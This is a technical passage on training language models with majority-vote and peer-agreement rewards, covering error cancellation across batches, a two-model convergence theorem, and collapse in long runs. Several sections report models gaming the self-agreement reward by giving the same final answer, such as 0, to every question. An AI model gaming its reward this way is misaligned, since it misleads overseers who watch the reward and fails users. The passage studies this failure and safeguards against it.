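Liu also used the panel to choose among 12 solutions that Qwen3-235B had written for each problem. Qwen's most frequent answer was correct on 11 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. The answer that the most panel members supported was correct on 17, which were all the problems for which Qwen had written a correct solution. The gains were smaller elsewhere, at 7.2 points on OlympiadBench and 0.5 to 6.7 on the other five benchmarks. On all four benchmarks where Liu compared them, the panel did at least as well as four reward models trained to judge solutions.

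Part of this advantage could come from consulting models that are better than Qwen at some problems. To isolate the effect of diversity, Liu compared panels of different models with panels made by sampling one model repeatedly, at the same average accuracy. The panels of different models scored 12.5 to 16.7 points better on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, but the difference was between −0.8 and 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

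Liu's error correlations follow the same order as Yang and colleagues' results. They average 0.68 for one model sampled repeatedly, 0.52 for models of one family and 0.47 for models of different families. However, the last two averages differ mainly because of AIME 2024. On GSM8K, GPQA and AIME 2025, the models from different families had slightly more correlated errors than the three Qwen models did. A model from a different family is a reasonable first choice for a peer, but only measurement can show whether a particular pair makes different errors.

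### Errors that cancel across questions

A wrong reward may do little damage, even when both models share the wrong answer behind it, because reinforcement learning combines many questions in each update. For each rollout, it calculates a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters to make that rollout more likely. It weights each gradient by the rollout's advantage, adds up the weighted gradients over a batch of perhaps 256 questions, and changes the parameters once. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the harm from wrong labels depends on this sum.

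They scored the same rollouts twice, once against the true answers and once against the model's own majority votes, and compared the resulting updates. They split the majority-vote update into two parts:

majority-vote update = (1 − β) × true-answer update + a perpendicular part.

The number β measures shrinkage, or how much of the correct update is missing. Misdirection, R, is the length of the perpendicular part divided by the length of the true-answer update. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, while misdirection changes the direction of the update.

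For Qwen3-4B-Base before training, shrinkage was about zero and R was 0.43, so the two updates differed in direction by about 22 degrees. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, R was 0.24 and the angle was 14 degrees. In the first batch, the majority was wrong on 76 of the 164 questions that Wilson and colleagues compared. Even so, they estimate that the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of those 76 questions. At common batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on it, so the other questions in the batch can outweigh a wrong label.

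This works because gradients add as vectors. A hundred vectors of length 1 that point in the same direction add up to a vector of length 100, while a hundred that point in unrelated directions typically add up to one of length about 10. Gradients from correct answers share a direction to some extent, since better reasoning on one problem resembles better reasoning on another. If gradients from wrong answers share no direction, the correct part of the update grows faster than the incorrect part as the batch gets larger.

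Let ε be the share of questions with wrong majority labels and B the number of questions in the batch. Let ρ_g be the average alignment between the true-answer gradients of two questions, where 0 means unrelated directions, and ρ_e the same for the errors, which is the error coherence. If individual errors and individual gradients are about equally large, then

R² = ε × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e)/(1 + (B − 1)ρ_g).

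Suppose 40 percent of labels are wrong and ρ_g is 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors are incoherent (ρ_e = 0), R is 0.26 for a batch of 256 and 0.07 for a batch of 4,096. If the errors are as coherent as the correct gradients, R is 0.45 for the smaller batch and 0.40 for the larger, and no batch size can bring it below 0.4.

In the measurements, the errors of majority votes were about as incoherent as random rewards. Their average alignment was 0.0004, compared with 0.022 for the true-answer gradients on questions with a correct majority. This incoherence also helps explain how a model can become more accurate than its own initial votes. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority was initially wrong on 66 difficult problems that it had not trained on. After 20 training steps, its majority was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

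#### Random and systematic errors at the same rate

The most direct test kept the number of errors fixed and changed only their pattern. Wilson and colleagues took correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and flipped some of them, either at random or by a rule. The rule marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest wrong responses as correct. The table shows the cosine of the angle between the corrupted update and the true one, as estimated for a very large batch. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a perpendicular one, and a negative value a direction that leads away from the true update. (Values slightly above 1 are estimation error.)

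| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Flipping rewards at random did not change the direction of the update, even when 30 percent were flipped, although the estimate at 30 percent was too noisy for a confidence interval. Flipping the same share by a common rule turned the update completely away from the right direction. Majority votes gave the wrong reward to 7.5 percent of these rollouts, and the resulting update had a cosine of 0.997 with the right direction.

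The harm from coherent errors depends on how large they are and how far they point away from the correct update. A trained reward model's errors were even more coherent than the flips by length, but its cosine was 0.98.

If each reward is flipped at random with probability ε, the expected update is 1 − 2ε times the correct one, so it keeps its direction as long as ε is below one half. The same factor appears in the classical theory. In Angluin and Laird's analysis, random noise at rate η multiplies the difference between a wrong rule and the correct one by 1 − 2η. Blum and Mitchell needed conditionally independent views so that one classifier's mistakes would look random to the other.

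Majority-vote errors always favor the popular wrong answer to a question, so they are not random in that sense. Wilson and colleagues' result requires only that such errors have no common direction across questions, a much weaker condition than independence. The mislabeled laboratory pages in the earlier example would violate it, because the link classifier learned the same false rule from all of them.

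#### What the measurements leave open

Although the update at each step was nearly correct, training with majority-vote rewards produced a worse model than training with true answers. Qwen3-4B-Base started with a majority-vote accuracy of 74.7 percent on MATH-500, using 64 answers per problem. After 20 steps, it reached 77.2 percent with majority-vote rewards and 84.5 percent with rewards based on true answers. Doubling the batch did not clearly close the gap at an earlier checkpoint. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues examined, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, so a small error shared across steps may build up during longer training. Their runs lasted only 26 steps and used a single Qwen model, from a family that can improve even with random rewards.

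The comparison also left out questions on which all rollouts were right or all were wrong, because rewards based on true answers produce no update there. Majority votes can still reward a wrong answer on such questions. When Wilson and colleagues included them for the first batch, misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75, although the estimated cosine for a very large batch stayed near 1.

All of this concerns a model's own votes. The argument about adding gradients applies to any source of labels, so it should extend to labels from a peer, but whether a peer's errors are incoherent has to be tested separately. A peer from another family might share fewer of the learner's mistakes and still have a consistent habit, such as rounding answers or using a particular unit. If the learner sometimes does the same, the reward would favor that habit on many questions at once. Low κ would not rule this out,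 because κ measures whether two models fail on the same problems, while coherence depends on what the errors on different problems have in common.

The nearest evidence comes from a test in which a frozen copy of the original model labeled the rollouts of the model trained for 20 steps. The copy's votes were almost as accurate as the trained model's, at 33 percent against 35. But they produced only 63 percent of the correct update, compared with 98 percent for the trained model's own votes, and the update was about 25 degrees from the correct direction instead of 14. Labels from another source can therefore be less effective than their accuracy suggests. An old copy is still much more similar to the learner than a model from another family would be, so this test doesn't show how coherent a real peer's errors would be. Scoring one model's rollouts against another's votes with the same method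 would measure that directly.

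## When agreement settles on the wrong answer

In a footnote to their 1998 co-training paper, Blum and Mitchell list the four ways two classifiers with conditionally independent views can agree perfectly: the correct labeling, its reverse, calling everything positive, and calling everything negative. Under independence, their graph of page texts and link texts has two connected parts, the course pages and all other pages. Two classifiers that never disagree must give each part a single label, which leaves four combinations. Unlabeled pages alone don't determine which combination is correct, so the learner also needs what the footnote calls a "slight bias" toward the correct one.

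In the web-page experiment, this bias came from the 12 seed labels. Reversing every label contradicts all 12, calling every page positive contradicts nine, and calling every page negative contradicts three. After 30 rounds, the seeds made up only about 5 percent of the labeled set, too few to outweigh a drift toward a false labeling. They mattered most at the start, when they produced two classifiers that already labeled about seven in eight pages correctly.

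Throughout the run, each classifier had to add one page it labeled positive and three it labeled negative per round, however lopsided its predictions were, so the labeled set could never fill up with one class. This fixed ratio did nothing to prevent the reverse labeling, because a reversed classifier could just as easily add one false positive and three false negatives.

Language models that give open-ended answers have far more ways to agree than classifiers do. Two models get full reward whenever they both follow the same rule for assigning one answer to each question, even if that rule is to answer 0 every time. Co-RL has nothing like co-training's fixed ratio, and only pretraining takes the place of co-training's seed labels. GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model may slow later drift.

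### Two models and one problem

Yang and colleagues prove how the starting point decides the outcome on a single problem. Let pA and pB be the probabilities that a rollout from model A or model B is correct, and treat all wrong answers as one answer. Each model samples K rollouts. If C of a model's rollouts are correct and its target is correct too, GRPO raises the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), in proportion to

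√(C(K − C))/K.

If the target is wrong, the log-odds fall by the same amount. The change is largest when the rollouts are evenly split and zero when they are unanimous.

Averaged over many small updates, the two models change as follows:

rate of change of pA = q(pA) × φ(pB)

rate of change of pB = q(pB) × φ(pA)

Here φ(p) is the probability that the peer's majority vote is right minus the probability that it is wrong. It is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below one half. The factor q(p) is always positive and sets the speed. It shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, so a model that nearly always gives the same answer changes slowly.

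With a majority-vote reward, each model's own p rises to 1 if it starts above one half and falls to 0 if it starts below. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states a similar result without treating all wrong answers as one. It finds that the probability of the model's most likely answer goes to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

With a peer-agreement reward, both models end up right if pA + pB is above 1 and both end up wrong if it is below 1. (If the sum is exactly 1, both approach one half, but the slightest disturbance tips them one way or the other.)

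The proof is easy when both models start on the same side of one half, since each pushes the other further in that direction. Suppose instead that A starts above one half and B below. A's votes then push B up while B's votes pull A down, and the outcome depends on which model crosses one half first. To find out, define

F(p) = ∫ φ(u)/q(u) du, from u = 1/2 to u = p.

F is zero at one half, grows with distance from one half, and has the same value at p and 1 − p. Under the equations above, F(pA) and F(pB) both change at the rate φ(pA)φ(pB), so the difference between them stays constant. If A starts farther from one half than B does, which is equivalent to pA + pB > 1, then F(pA) − F(pB) starts positive and stays positive. A therefore can't reach one half before B does, because F(pA) would be zero there and the difference could not be positive. B crosses first, and from then on both models rise.

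The table applies the result to two pairs of starting points.

| Start (A, B) | Sum | Majority-vote reward | Peer-agreement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2 | 1.1 | A right, B wrong | Both right |
| 0.6, 0.2 | 0.8 | A right, B wrong | Both wrong |

When A starts at 0.9 and B at 0.2, with 12 rollouts per model, B at first rises almost three times as fast as A falls. In a numerical solution of the equations, A has dropped to about 0.83 by the time B reaches 0.5, and both then climb to 1. When A starts at 0.6 and B at 0.2, A falls to 0.5 while B has risen only to 0.21. The peer-agreement reward then leads A to the wrong answer without helping B, whereas training A on its own votes would have kept it right.

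If there are only two answers, the correct one would win a vote over both models' combined rollouts when pA + pB > 1. A majority-vote reward makes each model settle on its own most frequent answer, while a peer-agreement reward makes both settle on the most frequent answer in their combined rollouts.

The result also depends on both models learning at the same rate. If A stayed fixed at 0.6, its vote over 12 rollouts would be right about 75 percent of the time, and B would eventually learn the correct answer. Mutual training fails for this pair because B's wrong votes train A toward the wrong answer before A's votes can correct B.

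### When the second model helps

Yang and colleagues give an example in which model A starts with 90 percent accuracy and model B with 20 percent on half of the problems, and the reverse on the other half. Each model averages 55 percent. Majority-vote rewards would bring both models to 50 percent, while peer-agreement rewards would bring both to 100 percent. But if the higher starting accuracy were 60 percent instead of 90, peer-agreement rewards would bring both models to zero, while majority-vote rewards would still bring them to 50 percent.

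According to the theorem, a peer-agreement reward enlarges the set of starting points from which both models end up right. It also enlarges the set from which both end up wrong, and each set grows from a quarter of all possible pairs to half. If all starting points were equally likely, average accuracy would be 50 percent under either reward. Majority-vote rewards would leave exactly one model right on half of the problems, whereas peer-agreement rewards would make both models right on half of those problems and both wrong on the rest.

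Any gain therefore has to come from problems on which the models start on opposite sides of one half, and the right model has to be surer than the wrong one on most of them. Suppose these make up 20 percent of all problems. If the right model is surer on 70 percent of them, training with a peer-agreement reward ends with an average accuracy 4 points higher than training with a majority-vote reward. If the right model is surer on only 40 percent, it ends 2 points lower. Answers that a model gives consistently tend to be correct more often, which favors the peer-agreement reward. But Yang and colleagues don't report how often the right model was surer, which could be counted using rollouts from the untrained models and the correct answers.

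### Testing the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the two models' rollouts are independent once the problem and the models are fixed, which is true by construction because each model samples its answers separately. Blum and Mitchell's independence is a much stronger condition, since it concerns how errors are related across different examples. Two models could fail on exactly the same problems and still satisfy the theorem's assumption. But their accuracies would then start on the same side of one half on nearly every problem, and the second model would make no difference. Correlated errors therefore leave the theorem valid but reduce the number of problems to which its guarantee applies.

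In the extreme case, two copies of one model start from the same point on every problem, so the theorem predicts the same outcome as for a majority-vote reward. Yet Yang and colleagues found that models trained with a peer from their own family did better on average than models trained on their own votes. In the training curves for Llama-3.1-8B, that peer was a second copy of the same model, so something outside the theorem must explain the difference.

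Treating all wrong answers as one works for yes-or-no questions but is too pessimistic for open-ended ones. Suppose both models give the correct answer in 40 percent of their rollouts and spread the rest over many wrong answers, none above 10 percent. Both votes would usually return the correct answer, and training would make it more common, but the theorem predicts that both models will end up wrong because the two correct shares sum to 0.8. The pair (0.6, 0.2) is also less dangerous than it looks, because B's wrong target harms A only if A sometimes gives the same wrong answer.

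The theorem also assumes that the models learn each problem in isolation, but Wilson and colleagues found that the other questions in the batch largely determine how a model's answer changes. If errors on different questions have no common direction, the rest of the batch can move both models toward the right answer even where pA + pB is below 1. It can also move them away from answers they both had right if the errors share a direction.

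Shared parameters also allow a kind of failure that the theorem can't describe. In the theorem, models can only settle on an answer that they already give to that particular problem. In long training runs, models have instead settled on the same answer to every problem.

### Collapse in long training runs

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the majority answer from 32 rollouts per question. When trained this way on MATH or old AIME problems, the model reached about the same peak accuracy as it did with true answers. When trained on DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, its accuracy on other tests roughly doubled, peaking after 400 to 600 steps, and then fell sharply. With DAPO's true answers, the model kept improving beyond that point.

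The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. When Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs, they found strings of essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This strategy earns the highest possible reward because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. They suggest that on hard problems, the strategy is also easier to learn than the mathematics. The same collapse appeared on MATH when training continued for more than two passes through the problems. Training included a penalty for moving away from the original model, but its weight was small (0.001) and it did not prevent the collapse.

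A model can still reason correctly after its final answers have collapsed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reproduces two responses that Qwen2.5-3B gave after 846 steps of training on science questions. In one, the model correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sugar, then gives 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derives the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answers 0. Both responses earned the full reward because all the rollouts agreed.

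*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards that a model derives from its own outputs. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. When it fell depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness, and much less on technical choices in training. The exception was small datasets, which avoided collapse even when all the initial majority answers were wrong. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Their explanation is that with so few problems, the model soon gives the same answer every time to each one, and the updates stop before it finds a shortcut that works for every question.

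In Yang and colleagues' runs, Co-RL was more stable than training with majority-vote rewards. With majority-vote rewards, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy collapsed late in training and Llama-3.1-8B's declined steadily. With Co-RL, neither fell, and both models ended about 22 points higher on MATH-500 than with majority-vote rewards. The two 3B models did not collapse with majority-vote rewards, but they were less accurate than with Co-RL for most of the training. In the main benchmark results, the extended version of Co-RL led by only 2.0 and 4.6 points on the same test, so the majority-vote scores there probably come from checkpoints saved before the decline. Stopping the majority-vote training in time would then remove most of the 22-point gap. Knowing when to stop requires labeled questions, so Co-RL's stability is most useful when none are available.

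Rewarding a model for agreeing with a peer makes the shortcut harder to reach. A model trained on its own votes gets more reward as soon as it starts answering 0 to every question. But if model A starts doing this while model B still answers normally, A's reward falls, which pushes A back toward normal answers. This protection lasts only as long as the two models behave differently. Models from the same family quickly came to agree on most questions, and as in classical co-training, learning from a peer becomes self-training as disagreement falls.

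The theorem predicts that the two models will eventually agree on every problem, whether or not their answers are correct. Models from different families still disagreed on nearly a third of questions at the end of training, so the stable curves do not show what would happen with longer training. Co-RL's runs made two passes through the training problems. Shafayat and colleagues saw the collapse on MATH only after more than two passes, though their training settings were different. He and colleagues group rewards from several models' combined votes with rewards from a single model, but it is still unknown whether a peer prevents collapse or only delays it.

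### What votes can't reveal

Wang and colleagues argue that a wrong majority is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision. Suppose a model answers 15 in 70 percent of its rollouts and 12 in the other 30 percent. The rollouts look the same whether the correct answer is 15 or 12.

Adding a second model doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the other answer is the correct one for the pair (0.9, 0.2). Every rollout stays the same, but the starting points become (0.1, 0.8), which sum to 0.9 instead of 1.1. The votes alone therefore can't show whether a pair meets the condition in Yang and colleagues' theorem. Checking that condition requires knowing the correct answers, as does checking Abney's condition on shared errors.

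Wang and colleagues give an example with Qwen2.5-1.5B on AIME 2025 problems, where only 0.8 percent of its rollouts were correct before training. Majority-vote accuracy stayed near zero throughout, while the share of rollouts giving the most frequent answer rose to almost 100 percent. Accuracy then fell to zero. Anyone watching only the vote shares would have concluded that training was going well.

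They tested four methods on this benchmark, including their own, and all four collapsed for this model and for Llama-3.2-3B, which started at 0.3 percent accuracy. Collapses were less common elsewhere. Across 30 combinations of models and benchmarks, training on plain majority votes collapsed three times, and training on the model's confidence collapsed 11 times. A very low starting accuracy is not the only cause, since one of the three majority-vote collapses happened on a mathematics test where Llama-3.2-3B started at 43.5 percent.

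### Restoring the safeguards with a few labels

The easiest safeguard is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1 percent of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on all the other tests was close to its best at that point. With 174 problems, the typical error in a measured accuracy near 50 percent is about 4 points, so this check can detect a collapse of 20 points but not a slow decline of 2 points.

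Labeled questions can also stay in the training set, as Blum and Mitchell's seed labels did. *TraPO* (2025) rewards a model for matching the true answer on labeled questions and the majority vote on the rest, and came close to full supervision with 10 percent of the labels. *GeoMin* (2026) uses the labeled questions to learn how correct and incorrect rollouts differ in their features, then uses those features to decide which of the model's own rewards to trust. With 10 percent of the labels, it did better than models trained on all of them. Both methods train a single model, but Co-RL could also use labeled questions by replacing the peer's vote with the true answer. The model would then lose reward on these questions if it began answering 0 to every question, even if its peer did the same.

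A third use of labels is to estimate how often the two models are wrong when they agree. Tri-training's acceptance test makes a similar estimate, but here the labeled questions are kept out of training. Before training, the rate for single answers from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B was about 4 percent, or eight in 200. Repeating the count during training would show whether shared errors were becoming more common. If they were, the trainer could drop the affected kinds of questions or stop training.

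Labels are most useful on questions where the majority answer is wrong. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that providing the correct answers to well-chosen questions of this kind greatly reduced collapse. But the experiment used the correct answers to find those questions, which is impossible in a real application. With two models, a practical alternative is to request labels where their majority answers differ, as Diakonikolas and colleagues' algorithm does. This misses any wrong answer that both models share, so part of the labeling budget has to go to randomly chosen questions on which they agree.

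Some safeguards need no labels. Counting how often the same answer wins on unrelated questions could expose a model that answers 0 to everything. Shafayat and colleagues delayed collapse by training only on the third of the DAPO problems with the clearest majorities. In another experiment, they took all the votes from the original model before training, which kept training stable with about the same accuracy. However, Wilson and colleagues found that votes from an old copy produced a weaker and less accurate update. Neither of these training methods corrects a majority that was wrong from the start.
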